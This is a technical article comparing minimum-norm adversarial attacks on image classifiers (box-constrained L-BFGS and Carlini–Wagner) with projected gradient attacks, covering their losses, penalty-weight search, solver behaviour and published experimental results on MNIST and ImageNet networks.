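# Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks compared with projected gradient attacks

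## What the attacks search for and how they use gradients

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a classifier labels wrongly even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make such images for every network they studied, with changes a person could hardly see. Since then, people who test image classifiers have wanted to find the smallest change that causes an error, because its size serves as a measure of robustness.

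Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest adversarial change using the optimisation routine box-constrained L-BFGS. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) addresses the same problem with a different loss and solver. Projected gradient attacks, best known in the version Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, instead fix a distance in advance and look for an error within it. All of these attacks compute gradients of the classifier, although some surveys classify them in a way that suggests otherwise.

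### What the attacker can see and compute

A classifier receives an image as a list x of n numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the label C(x). A final step called the softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, equal logits give each class a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives the class with the higher logit a probability of 0.88.

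Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 when that probability is 0.88 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how a forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass then applies the chain rule, layer by layer, to get its gradient. In training, the optimiser uses that gradient to change the network's parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and carries the calculation through to the pixels, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of them. Each such gradient takes two queries, one for each pass.

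These attacks require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and every parameter. Evaluators testing their own models have this access. Carlini and Wagner argue that the assumption is also reasonable for outside attackers, who can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the target model.

Attacks can also be targeted, meaning they must produce one chosen wrong label t, or untargeted, meaning any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Two papers can report very different distances for equally good attacks because the distance depends heavily on which labels are allowed. With one of Carlini and Wagner's best set-ups on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits,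 the mean Euclidean distance was 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest.

### How big is a change?

The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original, and a norm measures its size. Take a perturbation that changes three pixel values by 0.3, −0.4 and 0:

- ℓ0 counts the changed coordinates: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.7.
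- ℓ2, the Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of squares: 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

Carlini and Wagner think none of these norms matches human perception perfectly, and they don't say which is best. Conventions vary even within one norm. For ℓ0, they count a colour pixel once no matter how many of its three channels change, while some other work counts each changed channel. Szegedy and colleagues report a root-mean-square distortion, which divides the sum of squares by the number of pixels before taking the root. Their average of 0.058 for a small network on MNIST therefore can't be compared directly with the distances above. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so multiplying by 28, the square root of 784, converts it to a Euclidean length of about 1.6.

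### The two problems

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes the error. In its targeted form, the problem is:

> minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The last condition is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel in its valid range. For an untargeted attack, the label condition becomes C(x + δ) ≠ y, where y is the true label.

A fixed-radius attack starts from a radius ε that the evaluator has chosen, and maximises a loss L that is high when the classifier is wrong:

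> maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction between methods that minimise the perturbation and methods that constrain it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, derives both problems from a single one with two competing objectives, a low loss for the attacker and a small perturbation. Making the model's error more confident requires a larger perturbation. *AttackBench* calls ε the perturbation budget, but "radius" is less ambiguous because attacks also have a query budget, the number of passes they may use on one image.

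To illustrate the difference in one dimension, suppose an attacker moves an image a distance δ along a fixed direction, and the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 2 − 5δ. This lead falls from 2 to zero at δ = 0.4 and is negative beyond that. If a tie counts as success, as it does in Carlini and Wagner's condition, the smallest successful δ is 0.4. The linear formula has some experimental support. When Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The example leaves out the hard part of a real attack, which is finding the direction among thousands of pixel values.

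On this example, a perfect minimum-norm attack returns δ = 0.4. A fixed-radius attack with ε = 0.3 fails because it can only cut the true class's lead to 0.5 logits. With ε = 1 it succeeds, but it continues past 0.4 to δ = 1, where the loss is highest and the target leads by 3 logits, so the size of its perturbation is not an estimate of the smallest one. The box constraint can also rule out any adversarial example in this direction. If the direction amounts to brightening a single pixel that starts at 0.8, the pixel reaches its maximum of 1 at δ = 0.2, where the true class still leads by 1 logit.

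The two problems connect through the robustness curve, which gives the share of test images the classifier gets right at each radius. The smallest successful distances for all the images determine the whole curve. A fixed-radius attack yields one point per run and has to run again at other radii to trace the rest.

### Why the label needs a stand-in

Gradient descent lowers a quantity by taking small steps in the direction in which it falls fastest. It cannot use a label this way, because a label changes only in jumps. In the example, the label stays the same for every δ below 0.4 and then jumps, so its slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump. An attacker at δ = 0.1 cannot tell from the label whether increasing δ helps, but can tell from the logit lead, which falls by 5 per unit of δ everywhere. Cinà and colleagues explain that gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-norm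 problem directly for this reason, since the misclassification constraint is not differentiable.

The L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks avoid this problem by replacing the label condition with a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to outputting t. They minimise a weighted sum of that loss and the distance. A constant c, the penalty weight, sets the trade-off between the two, and both attacks have to search for a suitable value.

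Carlini and Wagner call the weighted sum equivalent to the original problem because, for some c, its best solution is also the best solution of the original. Szegedy and colleagues say their penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local dips), but a neural network's loss generally is not, so they describe their result as an approximation. This more cautious reading is the better one to use because, even when the right c exists, the solver still has to reach the best solution at that c, and Carlini and Wagner themselves warn that gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum.

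Fixed-radius attacks have a constraint that is easier to enforce. After each step, they can project the perturbation back inside the radius, which for ℓ∞ only requires clipping each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. They still use the training loss as a proxy for misclassification. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that increasing this loss by some amount is a sensible approach but does not guarantee a wrong label.

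### Every result is an upper bound

If an attack on the 2 − 5δ example moves in steps of 0.3 and stops at its first success, it fails at 0.3 and succeeds at 0.6. The adversarial example it returns proves that the smallest successful distance is at most 0.6, but does not show that the true value is 0.4. An attack that finds no error proves even less, since an error may exist where the attack did not search. Attacks also give only an upper bound on accuracy at a fixed radius. If an attack breaks 40 images out of 100, at most 60 can withstand every perturbation within that radius, and a better attack may lower that number.

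A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Carlini and Wagner accept that this is the sound approach, but found it much harder in practice. They also showed how loose an upper bound can be. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried, so the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

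### All of these attacks use gradients

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) divides white-box attacks into "optimization-based" ones, including L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, and "gradient-based" ones, but L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner also use gradients. L-BFGS is sometimes described, fairly, as a second-order method, though it does not compute second derivatives. It estimates the curvature of the objective from how the gradient changes between steps. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks, which sets its steps from running averages of past gradients and their squares.

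Wiyatno and colleagues may have added to the confusion by contrasting the "numerically-optimized" L-BFGS attack with the fast gradient sign method, which they say "computes gradients analytically". Both attacks can get their gradients from the same backward pass. The fast gradient sign method is faster because it takes only one step, while L-BFGS takes many and repeats the search for several values of c.

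Other reviews classify the attacks more accurately. Li and colleagues classify both Carlini–Wagner and projected gradient attacks as "gradient-based", then separate them by whether perturbation size is a penalty or a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) also lists Carlini–Wagner among the gradient-based attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) review the white-box attacks of the time, including L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner, and note that all of them need the model's gradients.

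Yuan and colleagues describe two attacks that work without access to the model's gradients. The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which combines candidate images and keeps the better ones. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) adapts the Carlini–Wagner loss but estimates each component of the gradient by slightly raising and lowering one pixel value and comparing the outputs. The Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values, so estimating a full gradient this way would take more than half a million forward passes. A white-box attack computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass. ZOO reduces the number of passes it needs by updating only randomly chosen values.

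The label matters because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples exist. Kurakin and colleagues explain that masking breaks the attacker's optimiser but leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. If a model seemed suspiciously robust to a projected gradient attack, an evaluator who believed that L-BFGS or Carlini–Wagner worked without gradients might run one of them as a check and take a second failure as independent confirmation, even though gradient masking could have caused both failures.

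The attacks differ in the problem they solve, the loss they use, how they handle constraints, and their solver. The table gives the most common form of each attack.

| Attack | Problem posed | Loss | Constraints | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | Cross-entropy for the target label | Penalty weight for the label; the solver itself enforces the box | L-BFGS, with curvature estimates from gradients |
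| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 version | Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | Margin loss, the difference between two logits | Penalty weight for the label; a change of variables enforces the box | Adam |
| Projected gradient, ℓ∞ version | Largest error within radius ε | Usually cross-entropy | Projection into the radius and the box after each step | Steps along the sign of the gradient |

In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the choice of loss mattered more than the choice of optimizer. They tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam on their objective. All three reached solutions of the same quality, but Adam got there sooner. Changing the loss altered the quality of the results by as much as a factor of three.

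The name "projected gradient descent" in the table has more than one meaning. It is a general optimisation method, much older than adversarial examples, and Kurakin and colleagues complain that it is a confusing name for one particular attack. Madry's version projects in the same way as the earlier basic iterative method and differs only in starting from a random point within the radius. Carlini and Wagner use the phrase for one of the three ways they tried of enforcing the box constraint, in which they clip pixels to the range 0 to 1 after each step. This involves no radius, and the attack still minimises the perturbation.

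## Running the box-constrained L-BFGS attack

To push an image x towards a target label t, Szegedy and colleagues choose a penalty weight c and minimise

> c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Szegedy et al. check whether the network gives the resulting image the label t, then repeat the minimisation with other values of c. They do not specify a loss, but cross-entropy for the target label is the usual choice. Carlini and Wagner's description of the attack uses the squared Euclidean length instead of the length. The square suits a gradient-based solver better because the length is not differentiable at δ = 0, where the search normally starts.

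### Which way to move c

Since c multiplies the distance, a larger c penalizes distance more and produces a smaller perturbation. The smallest adversarial perturbation therefore comes from the largest c that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which cannot be right for the objective they print, because a c near zero puts almost no penalty on the perturbation's size. Looking for the minimum would be correct if c multiplied the loss instead, so they probably mixed up two conventions in the text. The small perturbations they report suggest that their code searched in the right direction.

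Two inequalities show that increasing c cannot make the best perturbation longer. Let δ₁ be the best solution at c₁ and δ₂ the best at a larger value c₂, and write D for the distance term. At c₁, the objective for δ₁ is no higher than for δ₂, and at c₂, the objective for δ₂ is no higher than for δ₁. Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(D(δ₂) − D(δ₁)) ≤ 0, so D(δ₂) ≤ D(δ₁). The argument requires exact solutions at both values of c, which a solver may not find for a neural network.

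In the one-dimensional example, where the true class leads by 2 − 5δ, the cross-entropy for the target is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(2 − 5δ)). With squared distance, the attack minimises cδ² + log(1 + e^(2 − 5δ)). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2cδ = 5p, where p is the probability of the true class. At the boundary, δ = 0.4 and p = 0.5, so the minimum falls there when c = 3.125.

| c | Best δ | True class's lead | Result |
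|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.43 | −5.2 | Succeeds, more than three times too far |
| 1.5625 | 0.54 | −0.68 | Succeeds, about a third too far |
| 3.125 | 0.40 | 0 | Succeeds on a tie |
| 6.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | Fails |

Descriptions of the attack differ in which term the constant multiplies, which matters when reimplementing it. In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) weight the loss by a constant C and correctly look for the lowest C that succeeds. Dividing the objective by c converts a weight on the distance to a weight on the loss, so 3.125 on the distance is equivalent to 0.32 on the loss. Wiyatno and colleagues put c on the distance but describe raising it until the attack succeeds. In the example, an attacker who followed that description from a starting value of 6.25 would never succeed, and one who started at 0.01 would stop immediately with δ = 1.43.

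### How L-BFGS-B takes a step

L-BFGS-B is the version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable between a lower and an upper bound. In the 1990s, Byrd, Lu and Nocedal described the method in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*. They designed it for large problems where second derivatives are impractical to compute. At each iteration, it uses the objective's value, gradient and estimated curvature to build a quadratic approximation of the objective around the current image.

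The solver estimates curvature from past steps. After each step, it stores a pair of vectors, the change in the image, s, and the change in the gradient, y. A matrix B that describes the curvature should satisfy Bs = y for the latest pair. In one dimension, this makes B the change in slope divided by the distance moved. In n dimensions, one pair cannot determine B, so the solver starts with a multiple of the identity matrix and uses the BFGS formula to correct it with each stored pair in turn.

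"Limited-memory" means the solver keeps only the last few pairs and never forms the full matrix B. Keskar and Wächter (2016), in *A Limited-Memory Quasi-Newton Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Nonsmooth Optimization*, give 5 to 20 pairs as a common range. For the 268,203 input values of Inception v3, the full matrix would have about 72 billion entries, while ten pairs take about 5.4 million numbers. Byrd and colleagues discard any pair s and y whose inner product is not clearly positive. This keeps the quadratic approximation bowl-shaped, so it always has a minimum, even where the real objective curves downwards.

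The solver next applies the box constraint, which requires no passes through the network. It follows the direction of steepest descent and stops each pixel when it reaches 0 or 1, while the others keep moving. For example, a pixel at 0.8 with a gradient of −2 reaches 1 after 0.1 units of travel and stays there. The path bends each time a pixel stops, and the solver looks along it for the first local minimum of the quadratic approximation, called the generalised Cauchy point. It then fixes the pixels that are at a bound at that point, minimises the approximation over the remaining pixels, and shortens the move if it would leave the box.

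The line from the current image to the resulting point is only a search direction, because the quadratic approximation may be poor. The solver first evaluates the real objective at the full step. If the objective has not fallen enough, the original algorithm backtracks to shorter steps until it has. The standard algorithm that Mestdagh, Goussard and Orban (2020) describe in *Scaled Projected-Directions Methods with Application to Transmission Tomography* uses a stricter test, the strong Wolfe conditions. The objective must fall by at least a set fraction of what its initial slope predicts, and the slope along the search direction must also shrink in absolute value.

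Because of these trials, an iteration can require more computation than a plain gradient step. Backtracking needs one forward pass for each rejected trial. The strong Wolfe test also needs a gradient, so each of its trials takes two queries.

In the example, with the box ignored and c = 3.125, the solver starts at δ = 0, where the objective is 2.13 and its slope is −4.40. It has no stored pairs yet, so it uses a curvature of 1 and tries a step of 4.40, which raises the objective to 60.6. It then halves the step three times, getting objectives of 15.2, 3.82 and 1.33, and accepts the last step, which ends at δ = 0.55.

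The slope at 0.55 is 1.84, a rise of 6.24 over a distance of 0.55, so the estimated curvature is 11.3. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step back of 0.16, to δ = 0.388. The next pair gives a curvature of 12.2 and a step to 0.4002. The run has evaluated the objective at seven points, which takes 11 queries with backtracking or 14 if every trial includes a gradient. The first step used nearly half of these queries, before the solver had any curvature information.

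### The original experiments

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small MNIST classifiers and two large networks, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet was a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. QuocNet had about a billion parameters and was trained on unlabelled YouTube images. The attack on QuocNet targeted a car detector trained on its last layer.

For MNIST they measured the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training set to zero. The last column of the table gives Euclidean lengths, which are their root-mean-square figures multiplied by 28.

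| MNIST classifier | Ordinary test error | Root-mean-square distortion | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

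Weight decay penalises large weights during training. Among the linear classifiers, stronger weight decay increased the size of the smallest perturbation but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. The paper does not state which target labels the MNIST attacks used, so these figures are poor baselines for a new attack.

The published AlexNet examples use "ostrich" as the target. The average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065, about a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure, but the images are much larger. If distortion was measured the same way as for MNIST and the input has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 2.5, longer than for most of the MNIST classifiers.

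Random noise caused far fewer errors than the attack. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on either network with two hidden layers, although it was larger than the adversarial distortion for both. Even when noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, a classifier still had 51% accuracy.

The paper's more surprising result was that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also fools another. Examples made for the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors on the 100-unit network, and examples made for the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors on the 200-unit network. Both networks had no errors on the unmodified training images, so these errors come from the attack. Errors on the linear classifiers are harder to attribute to the attack. For example, the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay misclassified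 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the original images.

Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training set in half and trained networks on separate halves. Test images altered to fool a 100-unit network trained on the first half caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the second half, compared with 2.1% for unaltered test images. When they scaled the perturbations up from a size of about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size caused a rate of 2.7%.

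In the scaling experiment, making the perturbation larger without changing the solver restored much of the transfer. This suggests that optimisation-based attacks transfer poorly because their perturbations are too small. A minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the first network's boundary, so a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify the image correctly. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) attributes the poor transfer to L-BFGS being an iterative method that uses derivatives, but perturbation size is a simpler explanation.

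### Choosing c and knowing when to stop

Szegedy and colleagues do not report their values of c or their solver settings, but Tabacof and Valle describe their procedure in enough detail to run it. They start C at a very small value and double it until the attack succeeds, then bisect between zero and that value, keeping the lower half after a success and the upper half after a failure. Each L-BFGS-B run stores 15 correction pairs and has at most 150 iterations. It starts from the perturbation found by an earlier run (a warm start), which saves iterations when neighbouring values of C have similar solutions.

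If C has to double ten times before the attack succeeds, Tabacof and Valle's bisection needs another eleven runs, because it stops only when the interval is narrower than the tiny starting value of C. If all 21 runs use their full 150 iterations at two queries each, one image and one target take 6,300 queries, not counting rejected trial steps. Starting bisection at the last value that failed during doubling, instead of at zero, would save a run. It would also help to stop based on the ratio between the two ends of the interval, since a suitable C may be thousands of times larger for one network than for another.

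An evaluator also needs to know why each run ended. Byrd and colleagues stop when the projected gradient is small, meaning that a gradient step, clipped to the box, would barely change any pixel. The solver has then converged for this value of c, but the evaluator still needs to check the label. If a run instead hits its iteration limit with the wrong label, bisection lowers c as if it had been too large, which leads to a longer perturbation than necessary.

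A limit of 150 iterations may well be too low. In Byrd and colleagues' tests, one problem with 2,000 variables took 12 iterations, and another with only 44 variables took about 1,000 or more, depending on the variant. It is safest to save the shortest successful perturbation seen across all runs, because warm starts and local minima can make the last success longer than an earlier one.

SciPy's *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')*, a common implementation, has a default that can also spoil the attack. If the user does not supply a gradient, SciPy estimates one by changing each input by 10⁻⁸. Networks normally compute in single precision, which is too coarse to capture the effect of such a small change on the loss. The estimated gradient is then zero or rounding noise, and the solver can stop at the original image with a convergence message. Passing in the gradient from the network's backward pass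 prevents this. By default, the solver also stores 10 pairs and allows up to 15,000 iterations, with up to 20 line-search steps in each.

Untargeted attacks also require choosing a target class. Trying every wrong class takes nine full searches per MNIST digit and 999 per ImageNet photograph. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a library of attacks, instead moves the image along a single gradient until its label changes, then gives L-BFGS that label as its target. This takes little computation, but the first label reached along one straight line may not be the nearest.

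Batching is also awkward because SciPy's routine minimises a single number. An evaluator attacking 100 images together might sum their objectives, but the images would then share one step length and one set of stored pairs, so a single difficult image could shorten the step for the other 99. It is better to give each image its own solver and batch only the passes through the network, though the solvers soon get out of sync because some need more trial steps than others. Adam and projected gradient attacks avoid the problem because each image's update does not depend on the other images.

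### Where the attack struggles

L-BFGS-B assumes a smooth objective, but many networks make the objective non-smooth. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from ReLUs has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. Between kinks, the logits are linear in the pixels, and all the curvature in the objective comes from the softmax and the distance term. When a step crosses a kink, the gradient can change a lot over a very short distance, and the solver then records a very large curvature that doesn't match the actual curvature on either side.

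The strong Wolfe test can be impossible to satisfy when the function has a kink. For example, |δ − 0.4| has slope −1 to the left of its minimum and +1 to the right. The test requires a slope smaller in absolute value than the starting slope, but the absolute value is 1 wherever the slope is defined. The weak Wolfe test only requires that the slope is no longer strongly negative, so any point beyond 0.4 passes this part of the test.

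Kinks can also prevent the solver from identifying which variables belong at their bounds. Keskar and Wächter construct a two-variable problem in which one variable sits at its bound in the solution, but the gradient at nearby points on that bound always favors moving the variable off it. L-BFGS-B leaves the variable free however close it gets to the solution. In an attack, the equivalent would be a pixel that should stay fully white but that the solver keeps trying to darken.

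L-BFGS can still work on ReLU networks, so their kinks are better seen as a reason to distrust a failed run than as a reason to expect failure. Szegedy and colleagues' attack succeeded on AlexNet, which has ReLU units. Keskar and Wächter also cite tests on non-smooth problems without bounds, with 100 to 10,000 variables, in which L-BFGS was more efficient and more reliable than the alternatives.

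Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so in the example the attack with c = 1.5625 goes past the boundary to δ = 0.54. The right c also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves every label unchanged but raises the c that gives δ = 0.4 from 3.125 to 31.25.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy can also steer the attack in a slightly wrong direction. The attack succeeds when the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit, but lowering the remaining logits also reduces the loss. Some of the perturbation goes toward lowering them, so the first successful perturbation may not be the smallest. This is true even for a linear classifier, where the loss is convex, so Szegedy and colleagues' statement that their method would be exact for convex losses is too strong.

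Very large gaps between logits also cause a numerical problem. If the true class's logit exceeds the target's by more than about 104, the target's probability rounds to zero in single precision and its logarithm is no longer finite. Computing the loss directly from the logits, instead of taking the logarithm of the softmax output, avoids this. This kind of saturation is why the L-BFGS attack fails on defensively distilled networks.

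### Later quasi-Newton attacks

Tabacof and Valle used L-BFGS-B to study the space around adversarial images. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear and a convolutional classifier on MNIST, and the OverFeat network on ImageNet. They then added random noise to each image and checked its label. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation to move an image entirely out of the adversarial region, especially on ImageNet, so the attack was not finding isolated points. The original images kept their labels under noise much more reliably than the adversarial ones.

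Other researchers tried to remove the search over c. *Foolbox* includes an attack based on SLSQP, a solver that accepts nonlinear constraints. The attack minimises the squared distance while holding the loss at a fixed value. In a two-class problem, the boundary always lies where the loss is log 2, about 0.69, so one value works for every image. With ten classes, a tie for first place can occur at any loss between 0.69 and 2.30, depending on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. Fixing the loss at 0.69 guarantees at least a tie but will often change the image more than necessary.

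PyGRANSO, a solver that combines BFGS curvature estimates with general constraints, removes the need to search over a penalty weight. *NCVX* (2022), the paper that introduces the package, poses finding the smallest perturbation as a constrained problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies PyGRANSO to both minimum-norm and fixed-radius attacks. The solver only needs functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, so it can handle ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances and ReLU networks. Established solvers such as Knitro and Ipopt cannot, because they require continuously differentiable functions.

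It also gives an evaluator more information when a run ends. According to *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022), the solver's stopping rule measures both how far the solution violates the constraints and how close it is to a stationary point. If the violation is large, the solver has not found an adversarial example. If the violation is small but the point is not yet stationary, the solver has found one, and further iterations might shrink the perturbation. A penalty attack combines the two in a single objective.

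More recent work has tended to keep the formulation but replace L-BFGS with another solver. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), a study of networks that score image quality, adopted an attack that originally used L-BFGS but ran 1,000 steps of Adam instead "for efficiency reasons". *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) still lists L-BFGS among its attacks, in a standard form that tries the full step first and applies the weak Wolfe conditions.

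## Setting up the Carlini–Wagner attack for Euclidean distance

Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues, finding the smallest perturbation that gives an image x a chosen label t. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

> ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ) over δ, subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss f should be zero or negative when the classifier outputs t, and positive otherwise. The constant c multiplies the loss, whereas in the L-BFGS attack it multiplied the distance. Raising c therefore lengthens the perturbation, so the smallest adversarial perturbation comes from the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

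### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f. In the table, F is a softmax probability, Z is a logit, and "best other" means the largest value among classes other than t. The superscript + replaces negative values with zero, and softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of the same operation.

| Loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| f1 | Cross-entropy for t, minus a constant |
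| f2 | (best other F − F of t)⁺ |
| f3 | softplus(best other F − F of t) − log 2 |
| f4 | (0.5 − F of t)⁺ |
| f5 | −log(2 · F of t) |
| f6 | (best other Z − Z of t)⁺ |
| f7 | softplus(best other Z − Z of t) − log 2 |

The best-performing loss was f6, a margin loss. It measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit among the other classes, and it becomes zero once the two are equal. Some of the alternatives, such as f4 and f5, stay positive until the target's probability reaches 0.5, even though with ten classes a target can be the most likely class at a probability of 0.2.

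The table corrects f1 and f5, which are both misprinted in the paper. The paper gives f1 as one minus the cross-entropy, so minimizing it would make the target less likely. It gives f5 as −log(2F − 2), which is undefined because F is at most 1 and 2F − 2 is therefore never positive. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admits that two equations in the paper are wrong and says that rescaling constants fixes them, but he doesn't identify the equations.

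To compare the losses, Carlini and Wagner combined each one with three ways of enforcing the box constraint and ran all 21 combinations on 1,000 random MNIST instances. They ran each attack with 20 values of c, taking 10,000 Adam steps for each value. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance for random targets, with the success rate in brackets.

| Loss | Tanh substitution | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
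|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5 | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f6 | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The means cover only successful attacks. f2 with tanh appears to beat f6 because its mean excludes the 56% of instances on which it failed, presumably the harder ones.

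The loss mattered more than the box method. Replacing f6 with cross-entropy (f1) lengthened the perturbations by 25% under tanh, while replacing tanh with projection changed f6's result by only 2%. Clipping inside the objective was the only box method that made f6 much worse, lengthening its perturbations by 18%. In the paper's results, f2, f3 and f4 did worse than cross-entropy because they often failed to find an adversarial example, although the text describes cross-entropy as the worst of the seven losses.

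The 25% figure is uncertain. Once corrected, f1 and f5 differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient, so they should have produced the same distances. But f1 produced 4.35 and f5 produced 3.58, so at least one of the runs must not have used the corrected formula. If f5 was the true cross-entropy run, f6 improved on cross-entropy by only about 3%.

### How the penalty weight behaves with f6

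In the one-dimensional example, where the true class leads by 2 − 5δ, the attack with f6 minimises δ² + c·max(2 − 5δ, 0). Before the boundary at δ = 0.4, the slope of this objective is 2δ − 5c. If c is less than 0.16, the objective reaches its minimum at δ = 2.5c, before the boundary, and the attack fails. If c is 0.16 or more, the objective falls until δ reaches 0.4, then rises because the loss is zero and only δ² remains, so the minimum is at exactly 0.4.

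Cross-entropy has no such range. The table compares the two losses with c on the loss term in both cases.

| c | Best δ with f6 | Best δ with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.20 (fails) | 0.15 (fails) |
| 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.27 (fails) |
| 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.43 |

When the logits are linear, the threshold for c is 2r²/m, where m is the true class's lead in logits and r is the distance to the boundary. In the example this is 2 × 0.16 / 2 = 0.16. An image at a distance of 1.76 with a lead of 10 logits would need a c of about 0.62. For a linear classifier with any number of classes, f6 is convex, and an exact solver finds the smallest perturbation at any sufficiently large c.

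Using a huge c instead of searching for one can give a needlessly large perturbation, because gradient descent is not an exact solver. At c = 10, the slope in the example is −49.2 just before the boundary and +0.8 just after it, so the loss dominates until the label changes. This does little harm in one dimension, where there is only one path to the boundary. With thousands of pixels, the early steps follow the quickest route to a wrong label and distance has little influence on them. The solver may then settle at a point on the boundary that is farther away than necessary.

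Carlini and Wagner saw this on MNIST when they ran f6 with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew longer. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

### Why losses built on probabilities get stuck

Carlini and Wagner explain why the other losses fail by comparing how logits and probabilities change as an image becomes adversarial. The target's logit rises almost linearly, so the slope of a margin loss stays about the same and one value of c can balance the loss against distance throughout the attack. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the original image and steep near the boundary, so a c large enough to start changing the image is far too large once the curve steepens.

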